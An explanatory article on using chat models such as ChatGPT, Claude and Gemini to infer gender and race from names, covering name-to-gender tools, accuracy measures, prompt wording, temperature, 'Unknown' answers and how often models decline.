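# Using a general-purpose language model as a gender classifier: prompts, refusals and the effect of added context

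## Inferring gender from names, and why chat models were tried

Name-based gender inference means assigning a gender to a person based on their name, sometimes with the help of another fact such as their country. Researchers use it to compare women and men in datasets that don't record gender. For years they did this with lists of names and specialized software. Since 2023 some have instead used chat models, which are general-purpose language models trained to respond to requests in conversation, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Chat models do well on many names, but they do not always return a gender. The same model may return "female" or "Unknown", suggest asking the person, or decline, and small changes to the request can change its response.

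Scopus, OpenAlex and Web of Science, three major databases of scholarly publications, contain no verified gender field (Wang, Cervantez and colleagues, 2026, *The Legibility Gap*). Researchers who want to know how often women publish, or how often other scientists cite them, therefore usually have to infer gender from authors' names. *Gender Inference* (Alexopoulos, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) lists such studies of authorship in computer science and cardiology, citations in neuroscience and astronomy, journal editorial boards, entrepreneurs and online communities. Patent researchers face the same problem. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (Santamaría and Mihaljević, 2018) describes an analysis of almost 2.5 million inventors and 500,000 authors, for which the researchers had first rejected over 60% of the names because they could not assign them a definite gender.

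Firms and public agencies also infer gender from names to audit a workforce or count women among inventors. Some scientists run the names of the people they cite through an automated classifier and report the share of women in a "citation diversity statement". Wang and colleagues found 239 articles with such a statement, published between January 2020 and May 2024.

### How name-to-gender tools work

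A name-to-gender tool takes a name and returns a gender. Three commercial ones recur in the research literature: genderize.io, Gender-API and Namsor.

Genderize.io predicts gender from a large table of first names collected from the web, with the gender recorded for each bearer. According to Genderize's *API reference*, a query returns "male" or "female", the number of records behind the prediction, and a probability, which is the share of those records that match the predicted gender. "Peter" comes back as male with probability 1.0, based on 1,346,866 records. "Stewie" comes back as male with probability 0.94, but based on only 592 records, so a careful user considers both numbers. If the service finds no match for a name as typed, it removes the accents (José becomes Jose) and looks again, then tries to pick a first name out of a longer string. If that also fails, it returns an empty value.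 Users can restrict the records to one country, which matters for a name like Andrea, which is mostly male in Italy and mostly female in most other places.

Gender-API also starts from lists, which held about 6.1 million names from 191 countries when Alexopoulos and colleagues tested it. According to the vendor's description on SoftwareOne, a software marketplace, it searches the given country first, then the whole world, and then applies "normalizations" that correct typing errors and cover variant spellings. The service returns a gender, the size of the sample it used and an accuracy score between 50 and 99. It accepts full names, but Alexopoulos and colleagues found that using them could make results slightly worse because the software sometimes confused the first name with the surname.

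Namsor estimates gender, origin and ethnicity from the morphology of names, meaning the building blocks and endings from which names in a given language are made. A surname therefore helps, because "Andrea" followed by an Italian surname is a different case from "Andrea" followed by a German one. Published accounts of Namsor's data and method differ. Alexopoulos and colleagues report an analysis of 7.5 billion names, while *Do more heads imply better performance?* (2026), a study of scientific teams, describes a Naive Bayes model (a simple statistical classifier) trained on 1.3 million. Namsor also returns a probability with each gender, and its documentation suggests treating names at or below 0.55 as unisex. Domínguez-Díaz et al. (2024), in *Comparative analysis of automatic gender detection from names*, followed that advice in one version of their test and recoded every such answer as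 unknown, so doubtful guesses became missing labels.

### Four kinds of correct answer

Testing a classifier requires a reference label for each case, which is the answer counted as correct. Studies take these labels from four sources.

Recorded sex comes from an official or administrative entry, such as an athlete's sex in the Olympic records. Self-reported gender comes from the person. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (2026) uses self-reports to compare the three commercial tools on 11,999 runners from seven marathons, including Shanghai and Tokyo. A coder's judgement is what a human researcher concludes after looking the person up, or sometimes from the name alone. The majority gender is the gender of most people with a given name, and it is the same for everyone with that name. "Sally" is female in 98.4% of its occurrences in the database behind *Edge interventions can mitigate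 demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of computer science faculty.

All four agree for many people, but they can differ. Imagine an author called Kim who works in Copenhagen. The civil register lists Kim as male, Kim answers "non-binary" in a survey, and a coder who finds a staff page that uses "she" records female. The majority gender for the name depends on the population counted. In an example from Agify's *Name-to-Gender Classification*, a page by genderize.io's sister service, the name Kim is 70% female worldwide but 96% male in Denmark. A tool that returns "female" for Kim is therefore right by the coder's label and the worldwide majority, but wrong by the register, the Danish majority and Kim's own account.

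Each kind of label used to test a gender classifier has its own weakness. Self-reported gender is the closest to what most gender researchers want to know, but a classifier limited to "male" and "female" cannot correctly classify anyone who reports something else. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) cites a survey of 19,924 scholars by Lockhart, King and Munsch in which every tool misclassified all 139 non-binary respondents.

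Coders can agree closely with each other. In Pipal and colleagues' sample of cited political scientists, a second coder checked 75 authors and agreed with the first on 97.1% of the gender classifications. Agreement was lower where people had little more than a user name to go on. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) reports that human raters disagreed with the tool genderComputer on 18 of the 44 names it had labelled female. When the researchers looked into those 18, they found the tool right in nine.

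Hand coding also tends to leave out difficult cases. Domínguez-Díaz et al. reused 7,076 names that earlier researchers had coded from university websites, photographs, biographies and social media. They removed the 1,297 with no gender label before testing, which probably made the test easier than one on real data.

Software can correctly predict the majority gender for every name and still mislabel people. Pipal and colleagues sampled 10,000 Chinese given names in Pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, and deliberately included many ambiguous ones. On average, 79.7% of a name's bearers had its majority gender. A classifier that always chose the majority gender would therefore score 100% on names but mislabel about one bearer in five.

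### Measuring accuracy on 100 names

Suppose a tool receives 100 names, 50 of women and 50 of men, and produces these results:

| | Labelled female | Labelled male | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 women | 30 | 6 | 14 |
| 50 men | 2 | 42 | 6 |

Coverage is the share of all names that receive a usable label, here 80 out of 100. Conditional accuracy is the share of those labels that are correct, here 72 out of 80, or 90%. Total accuracy is the share of all names that are labeled correctly, here 72%. It equals coverage multiplied by conditional accuracy (0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72), so a missing label lowers it as much as a wrong one. Both accuracy figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the 90% can't tell that a fifth of the names had no usable label.

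Precision and recall are calculated for one gender at a time. Precision for women is the share of "female" labels that are correct, 30 out of 32, or 94%. Recall for women is the share of women the tool found, 30 out of 50, or 60%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 73% here. It falls sharply if either component is low, so a tool that labels only a handful of obvious names will not have a good F1.

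That protection disappears if the evaluator excludes the unlabelled women. Recall is then 30 out of 36, or 83%, and F1 rises to 88%, although the tool's output is the same. Terminology in this literature also varies. Domínguez-Díaz et al. use "error coded" for a rate that counts missing labels as errors and "error coded without NA" for a rate that leaves them out.

### The weakness on East Asian names

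All three commercial tools do worse on East Asian names, and much of the reason is spelling. In many languages, the written characters or pronunciation of a name can indicate gender in ways that the Latin alphabet does not preserve. For example, two Chinese names with different characters, one typical of women and one of men, can have the same spelling in Pinyin, and counting how many women and men share that spelling cannot tell the two names apart.

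Alexopoulos and colleagues measured the drop on the names of Olympic athletes. For women from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, the three tools had F1 scores between 93% and 96%, depending on the tool and on whether it also received a surname or country. For women from China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Japan, the scores were between 76% and 84%. The difficulty in this sample was mostly with Chinese names, so "East Asian names" is too broad a label for it. With a first name and a country, Namsor reached an F1 of about 95% for Japanese women but only 75% for women from China, Taiwan and Hong Kong.

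Some tools assign no gender to such names. Wang and colleagues ran gender-guesser, a free program built on a hand-checked name list, on the names of 4.5 million scientists. It assigned a gender to around 90% of Italian, English, German and Nordic names, but to about 10% of Thai, Indonesian, Korean and Chinese ones.

Adding the country helps less than one might hope. When Pipal and colleagues specified in genderize.io that their 10,000 Pinyin names were Chinese, the share of its labels that matched the majority gender rose from 70.4% to 73.7%, but coverage fell from 79.3% to 50.0%, probably because its table has too few Chinese records for many of the names.

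An accuracy figure from one population is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in another. *Do more heads imply better performance?* used Namsor partly because an earlier comparison, based on physicians with European names, had found that it misclassified around 2% of them. Among the authors the paper studied, Namsor agreed with a hand-compiled list for 337 of 384 names, or 87.8%.

### How a language model comes to associate names with gender

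ChatGPT learned to associate names with gender during training, although nobody built it to classify them. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, where names often appear near gendered words. A news story about a Maria, for example, soon uses "she" or "her". Learning this pattern helps the model predict such sentences, so training strengthens it, along with the links between names and words such as "actress", "father" or "Mrs". The result is something like genderize.io's table, except that no one can look up the count for a given name.

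Alexopoulos and colleagues included ChatGPT in their comparison for this reason, and it did at least as well as Namsor. They expected pronouns in newspaper articles to help, so they expected better results for athletes who had won medals and received more coverage. With full name and country, ChatGPT's F1 for women was higher for medallists, at 96.7% against 95.2%. But Namsor had a similar gap, 94.4% against 92.3%, so the comparison does not show that pronouns were responsible.

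Chat models also had practical advantages. A single model covers many naming traditions and accepts extra facts in plain language. In 2023 it cost about $176 per million names, compared with $999 for Namsor, though genderize.io cost only $29.

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about what models learn. The researchers examined Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, whose internal workings are open to inspection. These models turn each word into a long list of numbers, called its representation, which changes with the surrounding sentence. The researchers wanted to know whether a first name's representation reflects the proportion of people with that name who are women.

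They first looked for a direction in this space of numbers that corresponds to gender. They took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", placed both words of each pair in the same 6,000 Wikipedia contexts, and averaged the representations. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the direction *g* along which the paired words differ most. Next they placed each of 470 first names in one fixed set of sentences and averaged again to get a representation *n* for the name. The dot product *n* · *g* measures how far the name lies toward the female end.

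Separately, they asked each model whether a person with that name was male or female and compared its scores for "female" (*f*) and "male" (*m*) as the next word. The model's probability for "female" is then e^*f* ÷ (e^*f* + e^*m*). This second measure is close to what a researcher gets when using a chat model as a classifier.

Both measures tracked the real proportions, which An and colleagues took from US Social Security records and grouped into ten steps, but the answers tracked them better. In Llama, the correlation with the female share of a name was 0.87 for the answer and 0.65 for the internal measure, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. In Mistral, the figures were 0.91 and 0.40. Mistral's low internal figure is probably due to the measure more than to the model. A simple classifier predicted a name's majority gender 74% of the time from Mistral's full representation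 of the name, but only 68% of the time from the position along *g* alone. For Llama, the two results were almost equal, at about 75%.

The same experiments showed that the association changes with context. Mentioning that the person was a nurse raised the probability of "female", and mentioning that the person was a comedian lowered it. The probability changed most for ambiguous names such as Jody, and it changed little for strongly female or male names in every model but OLMo. A name-to-gender tool has no field for an occupation, but a chat model processes everything in the request, including details the researcher did not intend as evidence. An and colleagues used US names and small models, so the exact correlations may not hold for much larger commercial models.

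Developers also train commercial chat models to avoid responses they consider harmful. This safety training can make a model decline to classify a person by gender or race, even when it has learned the association well enough to answer.

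## The prompt as the classifier: wording, answer options and output format

A name-to-gender tool has fixed inputs and outputs, but a researcher using a chat model has to define both in the prompt, the text sent to the model with each request. The prompt determines what evidence the model has about a person, which answers it may give, and whether it can leave a name undecided. Two studies that give the same model different prompts are in effect testing different classifiers.

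Pipal and colleagues used a typical recent prompt with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two small commercial models. It opens "You are classifying the likely gender of academic authors based on their names", asks for a best estimate, and limits the reply to "Male", "Female" or "Unknown". The author's name and a two-letter country code follow. A program inserts each name in turn, sends the request and stores the reply. Other researchers' prompts combine much the same parts:

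| Part | Example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Name fields | First name, surname, country | The evidence available to the model |
| Question | "Is this person male or female?" or "Which gender is this name more common for?" | Whether the model classifies a person or describes a name |
| Permitted answers | f/m, or male/female/unknown | Whether the model can leave a name undecided |
| Output format | A single letter, or a JSON record such as {"gender": "f"} | Whether a program can read the reply |
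| Labelled examples | Five names with their correct labels | How the model interprets the task, and how readily it uses each answer |
| Confidence request | "Add a probability from 0 to 1" | Whether the researcher can set doubtful labels aside |
| Temperature | 0 | How much the replies vary between runs |

Temperature is a setting sent with the prompt. A language model computes a score *z* for every possible next piece of text, then picks one with a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If "male" scores 2 and "female" scores 1, and no other answer is possible, the model answers "male" 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and 88% of the time at *T* = 0.5. At a temperature of zero it always picks the answer with the highest score. Most researchers who classify names choose zero because they want the same label every time. However, a name with a 73% probability of "male"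 at *T* = 1 then gets the same label as a name with a 99% probability.

### Six wordings for 5,779 names

Domínguez-Díaz et al. tested how much the wording matters on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, OpenAI models that newer ones have since surpassed. They sent 5,779 full names, one per request. Their base prompt gave the name, followed by the instruction "On a first and last name basis, give me a letter answer only", with f for female and m for male. Five other prompts varied the label in front of the name, the answer words or the name fields. Accuracy here means total accuracy.

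| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| "Full name:" added before the name | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| "Full name:" added, answers woman/man | 95.5% | 96.1% |
| "Full name:" added, answers girl/boy | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| First, middle and last name in separate fields | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| First name only | 93.9% | 92.8% |

Adding the words "Full name:" to the prompt gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 100 more correct labels but did not improve GPT-4o's results. A prompt tuned on one model may therefore be no better than any other on its successor. Chance can't explain the gain, because the standard deviation of accuracy across 20 identical runs of the base prompt was only 0.1 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.2 for GPT-4o. Smaller gaps, such as the one between woman/man and girl/boy, deserve little weight. The other five prompts were run three times according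 to the article's methods section, but only once according to a table note.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell the most when the prompt left out the surname. With first names alone, it also labelled too many people female, by a net 2.4% of the sample, while the net error with every other prompt was below 1%. For a study that counts women, this bias is a bigger problem than the drop in accuracy.

The models labelled almost every name. On average, GPT-3.5 Turbo left fewer than one name per run unlabelled, and GPT-4o left about eight. Domínguez-Díaz et al. count this as a strength of ChatGPT, though they add that it could make users overconfident. The prompt probably explains much of the high labelling rate, because it allowed only two letters as answers and had no option for "I can't tell".

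*What Is the Performance of ChatGPT in Determining the Gender of Individuals* (Sebo, 2024) reported a similar result with a simpler method. Sebo pasted the first and last names of 6,131 physicians practising in Switzerland into ChatGPT, 500 at a time, and asked for their gender. The reference labels were the physicians' self-reported gender. He ran the full list twice with GPT-3.5 and twice with GPT-4. The models mislabelled between 1.2% and 1.5% of the physicians and left nobody unlabelled. On the same physicians, the total error had been 1.8% for Gender-API and 2.0% for Namsor. Most of the names were European, so this was a fairly easy test.

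Pasting a list of names takes only a few requests, but the user must then match each label to the right row, and one skipped name would shift all the labels after it. A script that sends one name at a time avoids this and needn't cost much. Domínguez-Díaz et al. put the price of 10,000 requests at $0.41 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $4.07 for GPT-4o.

### A "neutral" category and a birth year

Some names are given to both girls and boys, and a researcher may want the classifier to identify them. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2024) added a third answer, "neutral", and tested five chat models on first names from the United States, Canada and France. The reference labels came from birth records. A name counted as neutral in a given year if at least 10% of the babies given it were girls and at least 10% were boys. The test sets held equal numbers of male, female and neutral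 names, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 33%.

The table shows the percentage of US names that each model labelled correctly, first from the name alone and then with a year of birth added.

| Model | Male names | Female names | Neutral names | All names | Neutral names, with year | All names, with year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.6 | 96.7 | 16.0 | 68.1 | 14.4 | 68.5 |
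| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.7 | 30.0 | 71.7 | 7.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 13.0 | 67.6 | 6.1 | 65.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 64.6 | 85.8 | 53.3 | 67.9 | 56.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama 2 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 99.7 | 36.0 | 90.4 | 47.9 |

Most of the models labelled gender-neutral names as male or female, while Llama 2 called nearly every name neutral. You et al. suspect that Llama 2 defaults to "neutral" in uncertain cases because Meta trained it to give inclusive replies, but they did not test this.

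The low scores on neutral names may partly reflect the prompt, which defined "neutral" as a name "not predominantly associated with any single gender" and didn't mention the 10% rule. Under that rule, a name given to 80 girls and 20 boys is neutral, but most readers of the prompt would call it predominantly female. BERT, an older and much smaller language model that the researchers trained on tens of thousands of names labelled by their rule, reached 88.1% overall and 90.6% on neutral names. The category was therefore learnable, and not being given the threshold put the chat models at a disadvantage.

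Adding a year of birth to the prompt improved Llama 2's overall results but worsened Claude 3 Haiku's. The year should help with names such as Victory, which the US data label male in 1933, female in 2000 and neutral in 2016. But the prompt with the year also included a warning that a name's label might differ between years, so either change could have shifted the answers. In a separate check on French names, adding the country changed overall accuracy by less than two points.

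You et al. also tried giving the models labelled examples of names whose label had changed over time. On the US names, five examples raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 55.6% to 62.1% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 52.7% to 59.1%, but lowered Mixtral's from 54.2% to 45.6%. Unusually, each example name appeared twice, with different labels (Christie, for instance, as neutral and as female) and no year to explain the difference. With these examples, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku identified more of the neutral names, and Mixtral identified fewer.

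### Forced choice and the "Unknown" option

A forced-choice prompt permits only gender labels. Other prompts also offer "Unknown", which lets the model decline to classify the name. A researcher can score "neutral" as right or wrong because it describes the name, but "Unknown" doesn't describe the name, so it counts as a missing label.

Accuracy figures from forced-choice prompts and from prompts that allow "Unknown" aren't comparable, even when the models are equally capable. Suppose a model can reliably classify 60 of 100 names and can only guess the other 40. Under forced choice, it gets about half of those 40 right, for an accuracy of about 80%. If it answers "Unknown" for all 40 instead, its accuracy is 100% on the names it classifies (conditional accuracy) and 60% on all 100 names (total accuracy). A reader who compares the 80% from one paper with the 100% from another will wrongly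 conclude that the second model can reliably classify more names.

Two studies that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro got very different results. In one, *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles*, Jahara, Dredze and Levy (2025) checked that models would read the names in their puzzles as male or female. They asked about each of 120 common US names using three forced-choice prompts, one of which ended with "You must select one option." They kept the majority answer for each name. Gemini 1.5 Pro got every name right, and the three other models they tested got at least 98% right for each gender. That was good enough for their purpose, but using common names and a majority vote raises the measured accuracy, and the vote hides cases where the answer changed with the wording.

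Tubella Salinas, González and Martínez-Fernández (2025) classified a harder set of names in *Exploring the Role of Women in Hugging Face Organizations*. They wanted to know how many women belonged to organizations on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share machine-learning models. Their prompt gave a name, a location if available, and two labelled examples, one man and one woman. The model could answer "Male", "Female" or "Unknown". They included "Unknown" so that the model would not have to guess and sometimes be right by luck.

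Before using the prompt, the researchers compared three models' classifications of 360 users with their own. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches: κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. All three models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached only "moderate" agreement, which usually means 0.41 to 0.60. The human coders had the advantage of seeing photographs, posts and other profiles, but the researchers had refined the prompt on these same 360 users, which should have favoured the models. They conclude that the method can't reliably replace human judgement.

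They chose Gemini 1.5 Pro for its speed and cost and applied it to 14,988 members. The gender of 29.9% remained unknown. Women made up 12.1% of all members, or 17.2% of those with a gender label.

The names differed between these two studies as well as the prompts, so the gap can't be put down to the "Unknown" option alone. Pipal and colleagues held the names constant. They ran several wordings on the same 200 Chinese names in Pinyin and scored the labels against each name's majority gender. Three of the wordings gave these results:

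| Wording | Haiku 4.5: coverage | Haiku 4.5: conditional accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash: coverage | Gemini 2.5 Flash: conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt, with "Unknown" | 8% | 94% | 26% | 94% |
| Five labelled example names | 49% | 77% | 43% | 92% |
| Which gender is the name more commonly associated with? | 100% | 55% | 81% | 81% |

With the base prompt, Haiku labelled only 16 of the 200 names (8%) and got 15 right, so its high conditional accuracy rests on very few names. When the question was about the name instead of the author, Haiku labelled all 200 but did barely better than chance. Its total accuracy still rose from about 8% to 55%, because even guesses are right about half the time. Pipal and colleagues kept the base prompt for their main study because every wording that raised coverage lowered conditional accuracy. That suits a researcher who prefers missing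 labels to wrong ones, but one who needs a label for every name would have to use a different wording and accept that many of the labels are guesses.

### Prompts that leave out the list of answers

A model can also give an answer that the researcher has no category for. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) measured how often this happens when models infer race or ethnicity from names. Five models classified 2,000 Florida voters, 500 from each of four self-reported racial groups, using six prompts. The default prompt called the model an expert in American names, gave the voter's full name and county, and listed five permitted categories. The other prompts dropped the expert line, added instructions about naming customs, added five or ten labelled examples, or cut everything except the name and location.

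Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy stayed between 77.2% and 80.8% across all six prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 74.9% with the default prompt to 7.2% with the minimal one, because 1,842 of its 2,000 replies were outside the five categories. The newer DeepSeek-V4 dropped from 75.4% to 35.2% for the same reason. Under the minimal prompt, some models refused to classify certain voters, and others named a group that wasn't on the list. Labelled examples also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. With five examples, 859 of its replies were unusable.

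Dasanaike scored unusable replies as errors. Leaving them out would have reversed the ranking, putting the minimal prompt, the worst in the test, above the default. GPT-4o gave only 158 usable replies to the minimal prompt, but about 144 of them (91%) were correct. Dasanaike advises stating the task and listing the permitted categories.

Many newer models let users set how much text the model generates to work through a problem before it answers, and this can matter as much as the prompt's wording. Dasanaike compared low and high settings for classifying the race of 8,000 voters in four states. The high setting raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 76.2% to 78.0%, but lowered GPT-6 Luna's from 74.4% to 61.4% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 73.2% to 33.0%. At the high setting, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of the voters White, although only a quarter of them were. The effect may differ for gender, but anyone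 who reports a result from such a model should say which setting produced it.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Genderize.io's probability is a share of records, so a user can see where it comes from. A chat model that adds "0.99" to its answer has generated that number the same way as the rest of its reply. Domínguez-Díaz et al. tried several ways to get a useful confidence score from ChatGPT and gave up. When they asked for a number, it returned 0.99 or, in a few cases, 0.75. Other attempts produced at best two levels, "medium" and "high". A researcher can't set a cut-off as finely with two values as with Namsor's probabilities.

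Another option is to read the probability that the model assigned to the label, as An and colleagues did with small open models. These probabilities can be too high. Dasanaike checked GPT-4o's probabilities on Florida voters using expected calibration error, which groups predictions by probability, takes the gap in each group between the average probability and the share that were correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. GPT-4o scored 0.16, the error a model would have if it gave every label a probability of 95% and 79% of the labels were correct. A simple classifier that Dasanaike trained on labels from a language model scored 0.03. Gemini 3.0 Flash, the most accurate model in his main test, did not provide these probabilities.

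### Repeat runs and replaced models

Running the same prompt on the same names twice usually produces nearly the same totals, but more individual labels can change than the difference in totals would indicate. In Sebo's test, GPT-3.5 made 75 errors in the first round and 83 in the second, and kappa between the rounds was 0.982. The sample was half women and half men, so chance agreement was about 0.5, and a kappa of 0.982 means that roughly 0.9% of the labels changed, or about 56 physicians. The error count differed by only eight because many of these changes cancelled out. For GPT-4, kappa was 0.996, or about 13 changed labels. The low standard deviations across the 20 runs by Domínguez-Díaz et al. also describe totals, not individual names.

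A temperature of zero removes most of this variation. Pipal and colleagues repeated their race classification for 200 voters at that setting. Haiku labelled 95 voters in both runs, and its labels matched for all of them. Gemini's matched for 184 of 185. These figures exclude voters who were labelled in only one run. By subtraction, Haiku had labelled 97 voters in the first run, two of whom lost their label in the second, while two others gained one. Four of its 200 results therefore changed, although the agreement between labels was 100%.

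Hosted models, which run on the vendor's computers, can give different answers even at temperature zero because shared hardware doesn't always round calculations in the same way. When two answers have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen. Pipal and colleagues also ran Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model with downloadable weights, on a laptop. It gave identical answers for all 2,000 voters in a repeat run, including those it left unlabelled, though this doesn't show that the answers were right.

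Over a longer period, the main risk is that the vendor will update or withdraw a hosted model, after which nobody can rerun the original classification. Some vendors offer dated versions, which guard against silent updates but not against withdrawal. Pipal and colleagues used a dated identifier for Haiku, ending in 20251001, but their identifier for Gemini, "gemini-2.5-flash", had no date.

A replacement model may also be less accurate than the one it replaces. In Dasanaike's comparison of 35 models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna were both less accurate on race than the much older GPT-4o in all four states. Every change of model therefore calls for a new test against reference labels, ideally on the names from the first test.

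Researchers can keep a copy of a downloadable model and run it again later, which may not be possible with a hosted model. Downloadable models are also no longer far behind commercial ones, at least for race. On Florida voters, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 78.6%, against 81.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best commercial model in the comparison. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far too large for an ordinary computer, and Qwen3.5-9B, which can run on a good laptop, reached only 61.2%. Researchers who use a hosted model can at least save every raw reply, along with the full prompt, the model's identifier, the settings and the date, so that others can check how the labels were scored even if they can't reproduce them.

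## What counts as a refusal, and why models decline

A name can end up without a label for several reasons, which a researcher can tell apart only by reading the raw replies. Suppose a prompt asks for the gender of an author named Robin Lee and permits "Male", "Female" or "Unknown". Five kinds of reply would leave Robin without a label, and the table gives an invented example of each.

| Outcome | Invented reply | What happened |
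|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | "I don't guess people's gender from their names." | The model declined the task |
| "Unknown" answer | "Unknown" | The model picked the no-decision option in the prompt |
| Hedged answer | "I would write 'they', or ask Robin." | The model gave advice instead of a label |
| Answer outside the permitted list | "Unisex" | The model used a category that the researcher has no place for |
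| Unreadable output | {"gender": "Fem | The reply broke off before the program could read a label |

Off-list answers and unreadable output depend on the researcher's program as well as on the model. A strict script discards "Woman", while a more tolerant one converts it to "Female". A low limit on reply length can also cut off a reply before the label appears. Pipal and colleagues limited Qwen 2.5 7B to 12 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is enough for "Male" but too short for most explanations. They limited Gemini 2.5 Flash to 256, which included any text the model generated while working through the problem. A model that reaches the limit during that work can return an empty reply, which a researcher may mistake for a refusal.

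Researchers also use "refusal" in different ways. Pipal and colleagues apply it to explicit refusals, "Unknown" answers and unusable categories when the difference doesn't matter to their argument. A reader who learns that a model "refused" most names should check whether it objected to the task or answered "Unknown".

### "I can't tell" and "I shouldn't say"

The stated reason for a refusal may be a lack of evidence or an objection to the task. If the model responds that "Robin is a name for both men and women", an extra fact, such as Robin's country, might solve the problem. More evidence about Robin doesn't answer an objection such as "Assuming Robin's gender could be hurtful".

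The taxonomy in *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) starts from this distinction and divides refusals into 16 categories in two groups. Human annotators sorted more than 8,600 refusals from public datasets that developers use to train chat models. "Cannot" refusals include cases where the model lacks a skill, can't produce the requested format or has too little information. "Should not" refusals include those that cite privacy, the law or a developer's instructions. A reply that Robin's name is ambiguous would fit under missing information, and a reply that guessing would intrude on Robin would fit under privacy.

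One reply can belong to both groups. Von Recum and colleagues give the example of a request for a graphic image that the model is unable to draw and that its content policy also forbids. The equivalent for names would be "I can't determine gender from a name alone, and assuming it could reinforce stereotypes." Annotators could therefore assign several categories to one refusal. The researchers also considered a category for ethics but dropped it because appeals to ethics mostly appeared alongside other reasons, so a general worry about bias has no obvious place in their scheme.

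In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort refusals by the reason the model gives: no reason, a lack of ability or knowledge, the model's own rules, or something wrong with the request. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. Of the refusals, 70% appealed to ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. Asking for an author's gender is not harmful in the same way, so claims of inability such as "I can't tell" are probably much more common in that task. Refusals without a reason make it hard to study why models decline. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and a reply of just "Unknown" doesn't give one either.

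### How three models left names unlabelled

Pipal and colleagues counted each kind of missing label separately for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models classified the gender of 10,000 Chinese names, the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters, and both gender and race for 300 authors cited by political scientists. Every prompt included "Unknown" as an option. The figures are percentages of all names in each task.

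| Task | Model | Labelled | Explicit refusal | "Unknown" | Unusable category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Chinese names | Haiku 4.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4 | 0.0 | 71.6 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 | 0.0 | 92.3 | 0.0 |
| Gender, authors | Haiku 4.5 | 95.7 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 0.0 |
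| Race, voters | Haiku 4.5 | 49.0 | 20.9 | 29.0 | 1.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.8 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Race, authors | Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 10.3 | 15.7 | 8.0 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.3 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.0 | 1.0 | 10.7 | 13.3 |

Whether chat models refuse to classify people depends on the model and the trait. For gender, the models almost never refused outright, and nearly every missing label was an "Unknown". For race, Haiku explicitly refused to classify about 4,180 of the voters, while Gemini refused almost none.

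The 300 authors allow the cleanest comparison between the two traits because they appear in both tasks. Haiku explicitly refused to give a race for 10.3% of them and a gender for none. The names and the model were the same, so the refusals must have come from the race request, either the trait itself or the way the prompt described it.

Most of the unusable categories came from the scoring. The race prompt listed "Middle Eastern" as a permitted answer, but Pipal and colleagues scored only White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, so a label could be discarded even when the model had followed the instructions. When they counted voters labelled Middle Eastern as White, as the US Census does, coverage rose by at most 1.9 percentage points. Dasanaike's minimal prompt, by contrast, gave GPT-4o no list of categories, and the model made up its own.

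### ChatGPT's objections in 2023

When Alexopoulos and colleagues tested prompts for their Olympic study in 2023, ChatGPT sometimes gave no gender and raised a concern about bias. They got answers after they explained why they wanted to know. They also tried asking which pronouns to use in a letter to the person, but ChatGPT too often hedged by suggesting "they" or asking the person. A third prompt included "Unknown" as an option, and when given only first names, ChatGPT chose it for 69,612 of the 134,732 athletes, or 52%.

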